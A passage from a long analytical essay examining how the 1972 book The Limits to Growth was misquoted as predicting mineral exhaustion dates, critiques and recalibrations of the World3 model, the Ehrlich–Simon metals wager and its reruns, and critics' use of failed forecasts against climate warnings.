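The supposed predictions come from a table of 19 metals and fuels in an earlier chapter. World3 did not produce this table. It starts from reserves, the amount of a mineral that geologists have found and companies can extract at a profit at current prices. The US Bureau of Mines put the world's copper reserves at 308 million tons in 1970, enough to last 36 years at the rate of use then. But copper use was growing by 4.6% a year, so the team also calculated how long the reserves would last if that growth continued.

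The calculation is short. Let U be the amount used in the first year, r the growth rate and s the number of years that the reserves would last at constant use. After t years of growth, total use comes to U(e^(rt) − 1) ÷ r. The reserves themselves amount to sU. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives:

t = ln(1 + rs) ÷ r

For copper, r is 0.046 and s is 36, so rs is 1.656. The natural logarithm of 2.656 is 0.977, and dividing it by 0.046 gives 21 years. The team then repeated the sum with five times the known reserves, to allow for discoveries. That raises s to 180 and the answer to 48 years. For petroleum, r is 0.039 and s is 31, which gives 20 years, or 50 with five times the reserves. All four results agree with the printed table. (The team slipped with mercury, for which they printed 13 years where the formula gives 11.)

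If use grows exponentially, five times as much copper lasts little more than twice as long. Doubling the resources in World3 helped so little for the same reason. With use growing by 4% a year, a supply that would last 250 years at the current rate of use lasts 60, and one twice as large lasts 76.

The table's allowance for oil discoveries was about right, but its growth rate for oil use was much too high. Ronald Bailey, the book's most persistent critic, revisited its figures in Reason's *The Limits of The Limits to Growth* in 2012. The team had started from known reserves of 455 billion barrels. Over the next 40 years the world produced nearly a trillion barrels, and it still had reserves of about 1.2 trillion. Together that is almost five times the original reserves, close to what the team had allowed for. If oil use had grown at the assumed 3.9% a year, the world would have used about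 1.4 trillion barrels in those 40 years.

Copper reserves grew too. Companies mined about 400 million tonnes between 1970 and 2011, more than all the reserves known at the start, yet known reserves more than doubled. In 2012 they were enough for 43 years at that year's rate of use, longer than in 1972. Known reserves mostly reflect how far ahead the industry has chosen to look, because a mining company has little reason to pay for exploration that won't bring in money for half a century. Bailey (2004) compared this to a householder not stocking all the groceries she will need for the rest of her life.

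### How the table became a list of predictions

Passell and colleagues were already confusing the table with the model in April 1972. Describing the standard run, they wrote that reserves of silver, tungsten, mercury and other vital materials "are exhausted within 40 years". Silver and tungsten are in the table but not in World3, and the table lists a life of 40 years for tungsten at constant use.

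The famous dates for when minerals would run out appeared later. Bardi (2011), in *Cassandra's curse*, traces them to an article by Bailey in Forbes magazine in October 1989. Bardi, a chemist who has written a book in defence of *The Limits to Growth*, quotes Bailey as writing that *The Limits to Growth* had predicted when the world would run out of eight minerals "at 1972 rates of growth". Bailey's years are 1972 plus the figures for growing use, except the year for natural gas, which should be 1994.

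| Mineral | Years at constant use | Years at growing use | Years at growing use, with five times the reserves | Year in Forbes | 1972 plus the fivefold figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 | 1981 | 2001 |
| Mercury | 13 | 13 | 41 | 1985 | 2013 |
| Tin | 17 | 15 | 61 | 1987 | 2033 |
| Zinc | 23 | 18 | 50 | 1990 | 2022 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 | 1992 | 2022 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 | 1993 | 2020 |
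| Lead | 26 | 21 | 64 | 1993 | 2036 |
| Natural gas | 38 | 22 | 49 | 1993 | 2021 |

Bailey kept one of the table's two conditions, that use would keep growing at the same rate, but dropped the other, that no new reserves would be found. He also left out the figures that assumed five times the known reserves. By 2004, when he testified to Congress, he was saying that The Limits to Growth had predicted most of the minerals would run out in 1992.

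Bardi thinks the claim passed from Forbes into academic economics. In 1992 the economist William Nordhaus published a critique of the team's second book, and Robert Stavins of Harvard contributed a comment. Stavins wrote that by the first book's estimates gold, silver, mercury, zinc and lead should already be "thoroughly exhausted", with natural gas to follow within eight years. According to Bardi, Stavins took this straight from Bailey. That is possible, but Bailey's list omits silver and has gas running out in 1993, so Stavins may have used the table or some other source. Bardi, who defends the book, also traces Bailey's complaint to the New York Times review, which contains none of Bailey's dates, and names the wrong column of the table as the source of those dates.

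The journalist Gregg Easterbrook repeated the claim in *A Moment on the Earth* (1995), writing that the team had projected the exhaustion of petroleum by the 1990s. Donella Meadows answered in a newspaper column (copyright 1995, though its host website lists it as Meadows 2012). She wrote that *The Limits to Growth* "makes no absolute predictions" and gives only "if, then" statements. She also reported that the Cato Institute had claimed the book expected modern society to perish by the 1980s, and that a Reuters report had implied it forecast mass starvation in China and India. She noted that nobody had ever cited the optimistic scenarios to accuse the team of being too cheerful.

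She had met Easterbrook at a conference some years earlier and had asked him how to stop the rumour. He told her that journalists looked things up in a computer database, where every repetition added another entry. He said all she could do was wait for someone to repeat the story and then get a correction into the database. In the column, she thanked him for giving her the opportunity to do so.

Easterbrook (2019) wrote in *How to Know When the Experts Are Wrong*, an essay for the Washington Monthly, that *The Limits to Growth* had used computer modelling to predict a collapse of oil supplies "as soon as 1992 and no later than 2022". Those years are 1972 plus the table's 20 and 50. This time he included the fivefold figure, but he still treated the two sums as the earliest and latest dates of a forecast.

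### What the book did predict

Donella Meadows was right about the minerals. *The Limits to Growth* did not say that oil would run out in 1992. Just after the table, it explained that how long a mineral actually lasted would depend on ore grades, mining costs, new technology and substitutes. In its chromium example, known reserves would last 420 years at constant use and 95 years at growing use. When the team also modelled rising costs and substitution, the result was 125 years, with mining gradually dying away as the metal became too expensive.

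A hurried reader could easily mistake the resource figures in *The Limits to Growth* for forecasts. The book described the number of years each resource would last if use kept growing as its "probable lifetime", and it said that copper "would actually last only 21 years" at the current rate of growth. It also opened with a 1969 warning from U Thant, the secretary-general of the United Nations, that the organization's members had "perhaps ten years left" to bring the arms race, population growth and environmental damage under control.

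The table still fails as a forecast if the fivefold figures are used. Six of the eight later dates have also passed, and the world still has gold, mercury, zinc, oil, copper and gas. The team's stronger defence is that they were working out what a growth rate implied, without claiming that the growth would last.

The claim about farmland also had a date and a condition. The team expected a "desperate land shortage before the year 2000" if population growth and the amount of land needed per person stayed the same. They assumed each person needed 0.4 hectares for food and 0.08 for houses, roads and other uses. At that rate, 7 billion people would need 3.36 billion hectares, and the world had at most 3.2 billion hectares of farmable land. The condition did not hold. Yields rose so much that cropland grew only from 1.4 to 1.5 billion hectares, according to Bailey. The team had already calculated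 that each doubling of yields would delay the shortage by about 30 years.

Still, "no absolute predictions" is too strong. In a passage that Bailey quoted in 2012, the team wrote that unless there was "a sharp rise in mortality", the world could look forward to about 7 billion people in 30 years. Elsewhere they wrote of "the 7 billion people expected by the year 2000". Mortality did not rise, and the population in 2000 was almost a billion short of that. This prediction had a specific date and failed, but it is much less well known than the oil prediction wrongly attributed to them.

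The book's main conclusion has not failed, because the period it covers does not end until 2072. The team wrote that if present trends continued unchanged, the world would reach the limits to growth within a hundred years, most probably followed by a "sudden and uncontrollable decline". They also looked beyond unchanged trends and reported that no set of policies they tried could prevent a collapse before 2100 as long as people left population and industry to grow freely, however good the technology. That is a strong claim about the real world, even though it rests on computer runs that the team refused to call predictions. Nobody could check it against events in 1989, which may be one reason why the table attracted so much attention.

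### Prices, substitution and data

The best criticisms of the book are about how the team built its model, World3. Passell and colleagues pointed out that it has no prices. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, so manufacturers use less of it or switch to something else, and mining companies explore for more. In World3, scarcity makes mining more expensive, which diverts capital from the rest of industry, but it does not lead anyone to look for a substitute. The team had included substitution in a separate model of chromium but left it out of World3, the model that produced the collapse.

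The reviewers also objected to how the team treated technology. In the model, industry and population could grow exponentially, but each technical improvement happened only once. Resources doubled, yields doubled and pollution fell by three quarters, after which growth was bound to overtake these gains. Passell and colleagues argued that technical progress was itself exponential as far as anyone could tell, and summed up the book as "Garbage In, Garbage Out". They also noted that an earlier model by Jay Forrester included a run in which crowding slowed population growth in time to avoid collapse, and that the team had changed the assumptions in a way that ruled this out. Two years later Leonard Ross, one of the three reviewers, said in an interview in *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974) that the book was "bold and ambitious" but fell short of "decent standards of scholarly inquiry".

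Suppose that efficiency and substitution improve fast enough for the use of a resource to fall by a fraction d each year. By the reserve-life formula, total future use is then only U ÷ d, and the reserves never run out as long as d is at least 1 ÷ s. For the 250-year supply in the standard run, a fall of 0.4% a year is enough. With growth of 4% a year, the same supply is gone in 60 years. Whether use keeps growing therefore matters much more than the size of the stock, and it can't be determined from geology. The team assumed that use per person would level off only at a high income, as it had for steel in the United States, and most of the world was still far from that income in 1972.

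Nordhaus had made a more technical attack in 1973, in a paper subtitled "Measurement Without Data". His target was Forrester's earlier model, which the team had used as the prototype for World3. He complained that Forrester had not taken a single relationship in it from actual data. He also found that the model no longer had to end in collapse once he included technical progress, substitutes and birth rates that fall as people get richer. The complaint about data applies less to World3, because the team plotted birth rates against income across countries and built falling birth rates into the model. But they admitted that they had very little evidence on how pollution affects life expectancy, so they guessed that ten times the pollution of 1970 would do almost no harm and a hundred times would do a great deal. When they tried other curves, the general pattern stayed the same.

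In the same year a group at the University of Sussex published *Models of Doom*, for which they had rerun World3. They replaced the one-off improvements in finding resources, growing food and controlling pollution with continuous ones of about 1% or 2% a year, and this put off the collapse indefinitely. Bardi grants that Nordhaus and the Sussex group raised interesting points, but thinks neither showed the book's basic assumptions to be wrong. He is right that nobody can prove that technology will improve by 2% a year forever. But *The Limits to Growth* had claimed that technology could not prevent collapse, and the Sussex runs show that this conclusion followed from how World3 represented technology.

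Later pollution figures partly support the critics. Bailey reported in 2012 that the US economy had tripled since 1970 while federally regulated air pollutants had fallen by nearly 60%. In the model, an economy could not grow that much while becoming that much cleaner. Carbon dioxide is different, because few governments had tried to limit it. Bailey conceded that the team had been "actually pretty good" at projecting how much of it would build up in the atmosphere.

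Forrester seems to have had second thoughts about the emphasis on minerals. He did not write the book, but American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* identifies him as the principal architect of its modelling scheme. Bailey visited him at MIT around 1990, asked what had happened, and reports that he replied, "I think we stressed the physical resources side a little too much." Bailey is an opponent and quotes only one sentence, but that sentence fairly describes the standard run, in which a shortage of resources starts the collapse.

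### Comparing World3 with later data

Several researchers have since compared the scenarios with what happened. Turner, an Australian physicist, compared 30 years of data with the runs from the 1972 book (Turner 2008). The standard run fitted best, and it did so again in 2012 when he used 40 years of data. Defenders of the book often cite this result, but it is weaker than it sounds because the standard run mostly shows growth up to the early 2000s. Critics never disputed that the world economy would grow for 30 years, only the decline that comes afterwards, which data from before the downturn cannot test.

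Branderhorst (2020), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, has the same difficulty and is frank about it. This was a Harvard master's thesis, and the journal version came out in 2021 under the author's other surname, Herrington. She took four scenarios from the 2004 edition of the model:

- "business as usual", the successor to the standard run
- a version with twice the resources, in which pollution causes the collapse
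- "comprehensive technology", in which innovation is very fast and the decline is moderate
- "stabilized world", in which people limit growth and avoid collapse

She compared them with data on ten variables, including population, births, deaths, food, industrial output and pollution. For each variable she measured the gap between model and data, the difference in their rates of change, and the average error over the whole period. The doubled-resources and technology scenarios fit the data best, about equally well, and the stabilised-world scenario fit worst. She had expected business as usual to fit best.

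However, all four scenarios fitted the data closely, which Branderhorst took as a sign of the model's accuracy. It also means the data did not distinguish between collapse and stability. She noted that several of the curves separate clearly only after 2020, and that a few more years of data could reverse her ranking.

Nebel, Kling and colleagues adjusted the model itself in *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023). They had a computer vary 35 of its parameters one at a time and keep the values that best fit eight data series, most of them 50 years long. This reduced the overall error by 18% compared with business as usual. The adjusted model still overshoots and collapses, with slightly higher peaks for food and industry. Its decline begins between 2024 and 2030, again because of a shortage of resources.

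This is the most specific date that anyone has attached to World3, and there are good reasons to distrust it. A model with so many adjustable parameters can fit eight fairly smooth curves without getting the causes right. Some of the new values are strange. The delay before pollution takes effect rises from 20 years to 116, and the share of working-age people in the labour force rises from 75% to 102%, which is impossible. The adjusted model also fits food, resources and human welfare worse than business as usual does. The two quantities that could cause the collapse are the hardest to measure, so Nebel and colleagues had to use fossil fuel consumption for all resources and carbon dioxide in the air for all pollution. They also warn against relying on the timing of the peak.

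They did think that a turn might be starting. Growth in industrial production had slowed, though it had not reversed. The UN's Human Development Index had fallen after 2019, and the world's death rate had risen in 2020 for the first time since 1964, both largely because of the pandemic. By 2023 the death rate was back to about its earlier level and the index was higher than in 2019. The New York Times reviewers had read the standard run as showing a fall in income per person in about 2020. Income per person did fall that year, but this was also because of the pandemic, and most of the loss was gone by the end of 2021.

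The decline had not begun by the end of 2025. World industrial output was still growing, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization put that year's cereal harvest at a record of about 3 billion tonnes. Full-year figures for 2026 are not out yet, and Nebel and colleagues gave a period that runs to 2030. A recession before then would not by itself prove them right. In World3, output falls because extracting fuels and metals takes a growing share of the world's capital, so the fall should last for many years and come with a steep rise in the cost of mining and drilling.

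## The Ehrlich–Simon wager: terms, result and reruns

If minerals are running short, they should become harder to extract and eventually more expensive. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that prices would not rise. Paul Ehrlich accepted, chose five metals and lost. People have argued ever since about what his loss proved, and many misstate its size.

### Why Simon expected scarcity to fall

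Simon agreed with Ehrlich that a growing population uses more of everything and can push prices up for a time. Unlike Ehrlich, he expected prices to end up lower than before the shortage. As HumanProgress explains his theory, people respond to a high price by using less of the material, looking for new supplies, inventing substitutes and recycling. The new mines and substitutes remain after the shortage ends, so buyers have more choice than before. Simon welcomed population growth because it also meant more inventors.

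Simon called natural resources practically infinite. According to Econlib, he argued that a line is finite only if two points mark its ends, and that nobody could treat the edge of the Earth as the limit of humanity's resources, because people might one day use materials from space. Paul Sabin, a historian at Yale, is critical of such claims. Simon also claimed that people would learn to make copper out of other metals, but Sabin (2013), in *Betting the Future of the Planet*, a chapter of his book *The Bet*, finds that he never credibly explained how.

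Under the theory, substitution can be as ordinary as a food company packing its products in plastic when tin gets too expensive. But the theory doesn't predict how long a price will stay high or guarantee that a substitute will turn up. Simon knew this and, according to Econlib, always admitted he could lose the bet.

Sabin suggested in WUTC's *A Bet, Five Metals And The Future Of The Planet* that Simon offered the bet partly for publicity, because Ehrlich was a regular guest on *The Tonight Show* while Simon's side got much less notice. Simon also complained that Ehrlich made wild forecasts and never suffered for being wrong.

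### The terms and the arithmetic

Simon issued his challenge in *Social Science Quarterly*. He thought Ehrlich's offer to bet at even money on England's disappearance was too silly to take up. Instead, he made "a public offer to stake US$10,000" that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run, according to the *Wired* article that Dunn (1997) reproduced in *ECON*, a mailing-list post. He excluded materials whose prices governments controlled. Anyone who took the bet could choose the material and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich and two physicists, John Harte and John Holdren, accepted "before other greedy people jump in".

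The Ehrlichs later wrote that the three scientists had never thought metals were a good indicator. They considered soil, forests, groundwater and the variety of species far more important, but took the bet because they didn't want Simon to say that environmental scientists were afraid to back their views with money. They also thought they had a good chance of winning, since all five metals they picked had risen in price between 1950 and 1975.

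The metals were chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon cut the stake to $1,000, over the objections of Ehrlich's group, and the two sides signed a contract in October 1980. On paper, Ehrlich's group bought $200 worth of each metal at the prices of 29 September 1980. Ten years later, the two sides would value the same quantities again, adjusting for inflation. Simon would pay the group the difference if the total had risen, and the group would pay him if it had fallen. The contract was void if the United States was at war on 24 September 1990. Iraq had invaded Kuwait by then and American troops were in Saudi Arabia, but the fighting did not start until January 1991.

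The payment to Simon, in 1990 dollars, was:

200 × the sum, over the five metals, of (k − P₁₉₉₀ ÷ P₁₉₈₀)

P is a metal's price in each year, not adjusted for inflation, and k is the factor by which consumer prices rose between 1980 and 1990. If the sum is negative, Simon pays. The inflation table in Official Data's *$600 in 1895 is worth $23,927.14 today* gives a k of about 1.586, so something that cost $1 in 1980 had to cost almost $1.59 in 1990 to keep up with inflation.

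Tin fell from $8.72 a pound in 1980 to $3.88 in 1990. The 22.9 pounds that $200 bought in 1980 were worth $89 in 1990, but needed to be worth $317 to keep up with inflation. That $228 shortfall was about 40% of the $576.07 Ehrlich owed, which Simon received by cheque in October 1990. All five metals together needed to be worth $1,586 to keep up with inflation, so the payment implies that they were worth about $1,010.

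This explains why sources disagree about how far the basket fell. HumanProgress puts the real fall at 36%, and $576 is 36% of $1,586. Other writers divide the cheque by the original $1,000 and get 58%, but that compares 1990 dollars with 1980 dollars. *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (Our World in Data, 2025) makes this mistake in saying that the $1,000 basket dropped by $576. The price changes it reports for the individual metals average a fall of only about a third. WUTC gives an average fall of 50%. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, says the real price of all five metals fell by more than 50%, which is certainly wrong for copper. Both figures may be loose versions of the 58%.

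At $1,010, the basket cost about the same in ordinary dollars in 1990 as in 1980, so the bet would have been close to a draw without the adjustment for inflation. The adjustment was fair, because a dollar bought much less by 1990, but some accounts miss how much the result depended on it. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) states incorrectly that all five metals had become cheaper even before adjusting for inflation, when copper had not.

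### What lowered the prices

From 1956 a series of agreements between producing and consuming countries regulated the tin market through the International Tin Council, which bought tin for a stockpile when the price was low and sold it when the price was high. Carlin's *Tin*, a US Geological Survey price history, recounts that the recession of 1981–82 cut demand sharply and that the Council borrowed from banks and metal traders to go on buying. Late in 1985 it reached its credit limit. The London Metal Exchange stopped trading tin for about three years, and the price dropped to around $4 a pound. Some of the pressure on the Council came from changes of the kind Simon had described, as miners had found rich new deposits in the Brazilian Amazon and manufacturers had replaced tin with aluminium and plastic. But his offer had excluded materials that governments controlled, so on a strict reading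 tin should not have qualified, because a group of governments propped up its price for half the period of the bet.

Tungsten's average price fell from $130 to $61 per short ton unit, the trade's standard measure. On those figures, tungsten cost Ehrlich nearly as much as tin did, and the two metals together made up roughly three quarters of the cheque. In *Tungsten*, Shedd attributes the fall first to the recession and then to rising Chinese exports. The price still fell in the last two years of the bet, despite strong Western demand, because so much Chinese tungsten was on the market. The US government was also selling off its stockpile throughout the decade.

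Copper mines reached peak output just as the recession began. According to Edelstein's *Copper*, the average price fell from 101 cents a pound in 1980 to 66 in 1986, and companies shut about a third of US mine production. Low prices discouraged new mines, so supply was tight when demand recovered, and by 1990 the price had risen to 123 cents. After inflation, that was about 23% below the 1980 price. This was an ordinary business cycle, and copper's result would have looked very different if the bet had ended in 1986.

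Nickel and chromium were the close calls. Both go mostly into stainless steel, and a boom in demand for it had pushed up the price of nickel in the late 1980s. Our World in Data finds that both were only slightly cheaper in real terms in 1990 than in 1980, and that in 1989 both had been more expensive. (*Wired*'s figures for chromium, $3.90 a pound in 1980 and $3.70 in 1990, imply a real fall of 40%. The metal trades in several forms at different prices.)

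Oil prices affected the prices of all five metals. Donella Meadows (1991) reported that some people thought Simon had been lucky, because the oil shock after the Iranian revolution had raised the price of anything that takes a lot of energy to produce, so the bet started near a peak. Oil then became much cheaper, and so did metals. She also listed substitutions that supported Simon's case, such as optical fibre for copper wire and hard ceramics for tungsten steel, and thought all the explanations were probably partly right.

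### Other decades and longer spans

Simon soon offered to repeat the bet for $20,000. Reason's *Losing Proposition*, an early report, says that nobody had accepted and that Ehrlich's cheque was for $1,000. Ehrlich would have done well to accept if he had chosen a distant enough date. The blog post *All bets are off* quotes *The Economist*, which calculated in 2011 that all five metals had risen in price since 1990. By then, an equal investment in each was worth more in real terms than in 1980.

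Several researchers have rerun the original bet over the twentieth century, and they disagree about who would usually have won.

| Rerun | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | The five-metal basket over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 (99 periods) | Ehrlich wins 61.6% |
| Kiel and colleagues | The same basket over every 25-year period (84 periods) | Ehrlich wins 59.5% |
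| Our World in Data | Each metal separately, decade by decade since 1900 | About even |
| HumanProgress | The basket, with prices divided by hourly pay, to 2019 (110 ten-year periods) | Simon wins 54.2% |
| HumanProgress | The same, without war years (73 periods) | Simon wins 69.9% |

Kiel and colleagues conclude that Simon was lucky, and they found that 1980–90 was among the 15 worst periods for Ehrlich's side. But their 99 ten-year periods overlap heavily. For example, the one that starts in 1950 shares nine years with the one that starts in 1951. The data therefore contain only about eleven separate decades, so the 61.6% figure is weaker evidence than it looks.

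The payoff rule also favoured Ehrlich. If one metal doubles in price and another halves, $200 invested in each becomes $400 and $100, which puts Ehrlich $100 ahead even though the two changes are proportionally equal. Over many decades of volatile prices, a basket like this will tend to gain value even if no individual metal tends to rise. This probably explains part of the gap between Kiel and colleagues, who tracked the basket, and Our World in Data, which scored each metal separately and found an even split. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treat the bet as a short sale by Simon, who would profit if Ehrlich's metals lost value but faced unlimited possible losses if they rose. They think he should have bet against as many materials as possible, since a broad basket is more likely to follow the general trend.

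The HumanProgress figures depend on two choices that help Simon. The first is to measure a metal's price in hours of work, a measure the bet did not use. The basket became 87% cheaper by that measure between 1900 and 2019, but nearly everything costs fewer hours of work than it did in 1900 because workers produce and earn so much more, so the result reflects wages more than metals. The second is to leave out years when the United States was at war, as the contract's war clause might suggest. The analysis counts the War on Terror as a war, which removes years in the 2000s when Chinese demand was driving up metal prices. The ten years to 2008 were the best of all for Ehrlich's side.

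Since 1900, the metals' real prices have fluctuated widely but changed little overall, while annual production has grown to 40 times its earlier level for copper and 250 times for nickel. Our World in Data takes this as support for Simon. It is hard to reconcile with Ehrlich's view that such an increase should make the metals much more expensive. It also does not fully bear out Simon's theory that each shortage leaves prices lower than before, though it is consistent with his challenge, in which he claimed only that prices would not rise.

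A broader basket of commodities would have suited Simon better. *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner, 2025) uses an index of 42 commodities and finds it below its 1980 level in 1990, 2000, 2010, 2020 and 2024. In 2005 Simon's widow, Rita, and the journalist John Tierney bet the banker Matthew Simmons $5,000 that the price of oil would not average more than $200 a barrel in 2010. They won, as it averaged $80.

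### What five metals could test

The bet tested whether the real prices of five metals would be higher on one day in 1990 than on one day in 1980. Ehrlich's main forecasts had been about food, which was not in the basket, and he and Simon were arguing about the long run. If Simon had lost, he could have said ten years was too short for the new supplies to arrive. Ehrlich did say something similar, and Meadows quoted him as saying he still expected the metals to become more expensive eventually. Ehrlich compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that things are going well so far.

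Some of Ehrlich's sympathisers thought price was the wrong measure. Meadows described their argument that cartels, speculators and governments influence prices, and that prices reflect physical scarcity only when a mineral is nearly gone. They would have preferred a bet on the quality of the ore, or on the capital needed to produce a ton of metal. Such a bet would have tested the mechanism in World3 more directly. But Ehrlich agreed to bet on prices when he expected them to rise, so the objection seems weaker coming after he had lost.

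Kiel and colleagues rightly object to using the result as an argument against environmental regulation. Simon's mechanism works through prices, and nobody pays for using up clean air or a stable climate. A company has a reason to find a substitute for an expensive metal, but no such reason to cut carbon dioxide emissions that cost it nothing. This is also the main point of Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), written by a friend of Ehrlich's shortly after his death. The friend goes too far in concluding that Ehrlich was therefore "ultimately right", because Ehrlich had also expected the metals to become scarcer, and he lost on that point.

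### The bet that Simon declined

In May 1995 Simon wrote in the *San Francisco Chronicle* that living standards and the environment had improved by every measure, in America and worldwide. According to The Scientist's *Notebook*, he challenged environmentalists to bet on "any trend pertaining to material human welfare". Three days later Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered to bet him $1,000 on each of 15 trends that they expected to worsen between 1994 and 2004.

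Econlib (2008) reprinted the list. Ehrlich and Schneider expected higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide in the atmosphere, more ozone near the ground and more sulphur dioxide from Asia. They expected less cropland, soil, firewood, sea fish, rice and wheat per person, as well as smaller tropical forests and fewer species. The remaining items were more deaths from AIDS, lower sperm counts and a wider gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity.

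Simon refused. Collins's *The Simon-Ehrlich bet* quotes a 1997 interview in which he said it was as if he had predicted better performances at the next Olympics and his opponents wanted to bet on the condition of the track. He wanted direct measures of how people were doing, such as life expectancy, calories and food prices. He also thought that bad government policy could make a trend worse, which would show little about free markets, and that countries clean up their pollution as they get richer.

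In 2021, Pierre Desrochers, Vincent Geloso and Joanna Szurmak worked out who would have won the fifteen bets Ehrlich and Schneider proposed. Their results appear in *Truth Serum*, a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan, who has his own bet with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky about the end of the world. Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. With more recent data, the score is nine to three, again with three uncertain. The choice of date matters. AIDS deaths, for example, rose until about 2004 and then fell steeply. On the measures Simon preferred, he would have won on everything except skin cancer. Life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 in 2004, and people ate more calories and more fish.

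Desrochers and colleagues conclude that events largely vindicated Simon's optimism. Caplan adds that Simon himself should have expected to lose on several of the fifteen trends. Population growth leaves less land per person unless farmers clear much more of it, and people stop gathering firewood once they can afford a stove. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to Simon's list, since Ehrlich could believe that people would live longer until 2004 and that the damage would come later. Both lists could come true together, and they mostly did, so neither would have settled much.

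Simon's refusal was reasonable given the wording of his challenge, which mentioned only human welfare, but less so given his boast in the same article that every environmental measure had improved too. His comparison with the running track also leaves out delayed harm. Carbon dioxide emitted in 1995 keeps warming the planet for centuries, and someone who will bet only on the current decade's life expectancy can't lose money on later damage.

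### Did the wager spoil the debate?

Sabin thinks the long quarrel made both men worse at arguing. Each had an audience that rewarded dramatic claims, and neither would concede anything to the other. Ehrlich kept forecasting collapse. Simon liked to point out that American air and water were getting cleaner, without admitting that this was partly because environmentalists' warnings had led to regulation. In Sabin's view, the bet came to stand for a choice between catastrophe and limitless progress, and politicians carried that choice into the climate change debate. Sabin, who worries about the environment himself, regrets this and thinks each man had something important to teach the other's supporters.

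Later retellings support Sabin up to a point. Karpf's *The two bets* describes how *Wired* portrayed Simon as a heroic truth-teller in a 1997 article, "The Doomslayer". But it is hard to separate the effect of the bet from everything else that divided the two camps. Simon was calling Ehrlich and his colleagues "false prophets" before the bet. Much of Sabin's evidence concerns the failed famine forecasts, which would have been just as useful to critics if Ehrlich had never sent a cheque. Sabin also says that money from fossil fuel companies amplified the attacks on climate science. His evidence for the effect on politics is mostly quotations from politicians and commentators, which can't show whether the public listened.

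Caplan takes nearly the opposite view, that betting improves debate. He points to the 1995 list, in which Ehrlich, who had once written of hundreds of millions starving, made fifteen mild claims that anyone could check. Caplan thinks the prospect of losing money was enough to make Ehrlich reasonable. That may be true, but people who bet also look for claims they can win, and these may not be the ones that matter. None of the fifteen claims was about collapse, and Ehrlich still predicted one after making the offer, telling an interviewer in 2011 that "society as we know it is going to collapse".

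Meadows, writing a few months after Ehrlich paid, doubted that such bets changed any minds. She compared Ehrlich's bet with one that the pessimist had won. In 1990 the climate scientist James Hansen bet Hugh Ellsaesser $100 that 1990, 1991 or 1992 would be the warmest year on record by three separate measures. Hansen won within six months. Ellsaesser said that Hansen had been lucky and that his own opinion had not changed.

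Ehrlich changed his mind, at least partly. Soon after he lost, he said publicly that the bet did not mean anything. He later told the friend who wrote the Legal Planet article that in 1980 he had not known enough economics to appreciate how well markets could bring commodity prices down.

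## How critics used the failures against climate warnings

Ehrlich's lost bet with Simon was evidence about his own forecasting. Most climate scientists had never forecast a famine or bet on metal prices, so critics who wanted to use his failures against them needed a further argument. Some say that the scientists who now warn about the climate, or their teachers and co-authors, made false predictions before and deserve little trust. Some say that predictions of environmental catastrophe keep failing, whoever makes them, and that global warming is only the latest. Others say that the alarm is a pretext for controlling how people live. Many critics make all three arguments at once, although each requires different evidence. Even if the critics are right about motives, the forecast could still be true.

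### Ronald Bailey

Ronald Bailey made these arguments early. In a 1989 Forbes article, he turned the mineral table in *The Limits to Growth* into a list of dates. In 1993 he published *Eco-Scam: The False Prophets of Ecological Apocalypse*, using the title to attack both the forecasters' record and their honesty. The book covered famine and minerals, and newer alarms about the ozone layer and global warming.

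In February 2004 a House subcommittee on energy and minerals held a hearing on how science affects public policy. Bailey (2004) submitted written testimony on how scientists had expected the world to look by 2000. Besides Ehrlich and the MIT team, he cited Harrison Brown, a member of the National Academy of Sciences, who had estimated in 1970 that copper would run out by 2000, and lead, zinc, tin, gold and silver by 1990.

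Bailey's best examples were extinction predictions, because they came from eminent people and gave dates. In 1970 Dillon Ripley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, expected 75 to 80% of animal species to be extinct by 1995. In 1979 the biologist Thomas Lovejoy, who said he was trying to be conservative, predicted that between a seventh and a fifth of all species would be lost by 2000. Biologists have never described most insect species, so the count of recorded extinctions is certainly too low. But Bailey was right that nobody thinks losses on that scale occurred.

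Bailey also quoted Lester Brown, who declared in 1981 that "the period of global food security is over" and was still forecasting scarcity in 1997. When Bailey testified, real grain prices were near their lowest in a century. Bailey did not mention that Brown had been right about India's failing harvest in 1965.

Bailey drew a general lesson from all this. Biologists, he wrote, think of people as "more clever herds of deer", but when people run short of something they "turn their brains and their social institutions to producing more". He concluded that environmentalists therefore kept making the same mistake, and that politicians should be very cautious about acting on "alleged environmental crises". The testimony refers to climate change only in the title of a book Bailey had edited, *Global Warming and Other Eco-Myths*, but his lesson about environmental crises in general covered it too.

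Bailey, who had urged Congress to "hold people to account for their past predictive failures", made a forecast of his own, which he credited to "many other demographers". He said world population would probably follow the UN's low projection, reaching about 7.5 billion around 2040 and then falling. It passed 7.5 billion in 2017 and 8 billion in 2022. Bailey also argued that growth was slowing faster than people thought, because the UN had cut its projection for 2025 from 8.4 billion to 7.8 billion in only four years. The actual figure was about 8.2 billion, closer to the older of the two projections he cited.

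Bailey soon changed his mind about the climate. In August 2005, after researchers had corrected errors in the satellite temperature records, he wrote in *Reason* that anyone who still believed there was no global warming "ought to hang it up". New temperature measurements had persuaded him, and his opinion of Ehrlich had not improved.

### John Holdren before the Senate

John Holdren, one of the two physicists who had joined Ehrlich in the metals bet, later held a chair at Harvard and became a prominent voice on climate policy. When Barack Obama chose him to run the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, critics could point to someone who had himself made both the earlier warnings about resources and the later ones about climate.

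A January column in The Patriot Post (2009), a conservative site, listed eight questions for senators to ask Holdren. The columnist wrote that Holdren had worked with Ehrlich for years and "joined him in predicting disasters that never came to pass". As examples, the columnist cited the two men's 1971 statement that some form of "ecocatastrophe", if not nuclear war, seemed "almost certain to overtake us before the end of the century", and Holdren's "expectation" that famines caused by carbon dioxide could kill a billion people before 2020.

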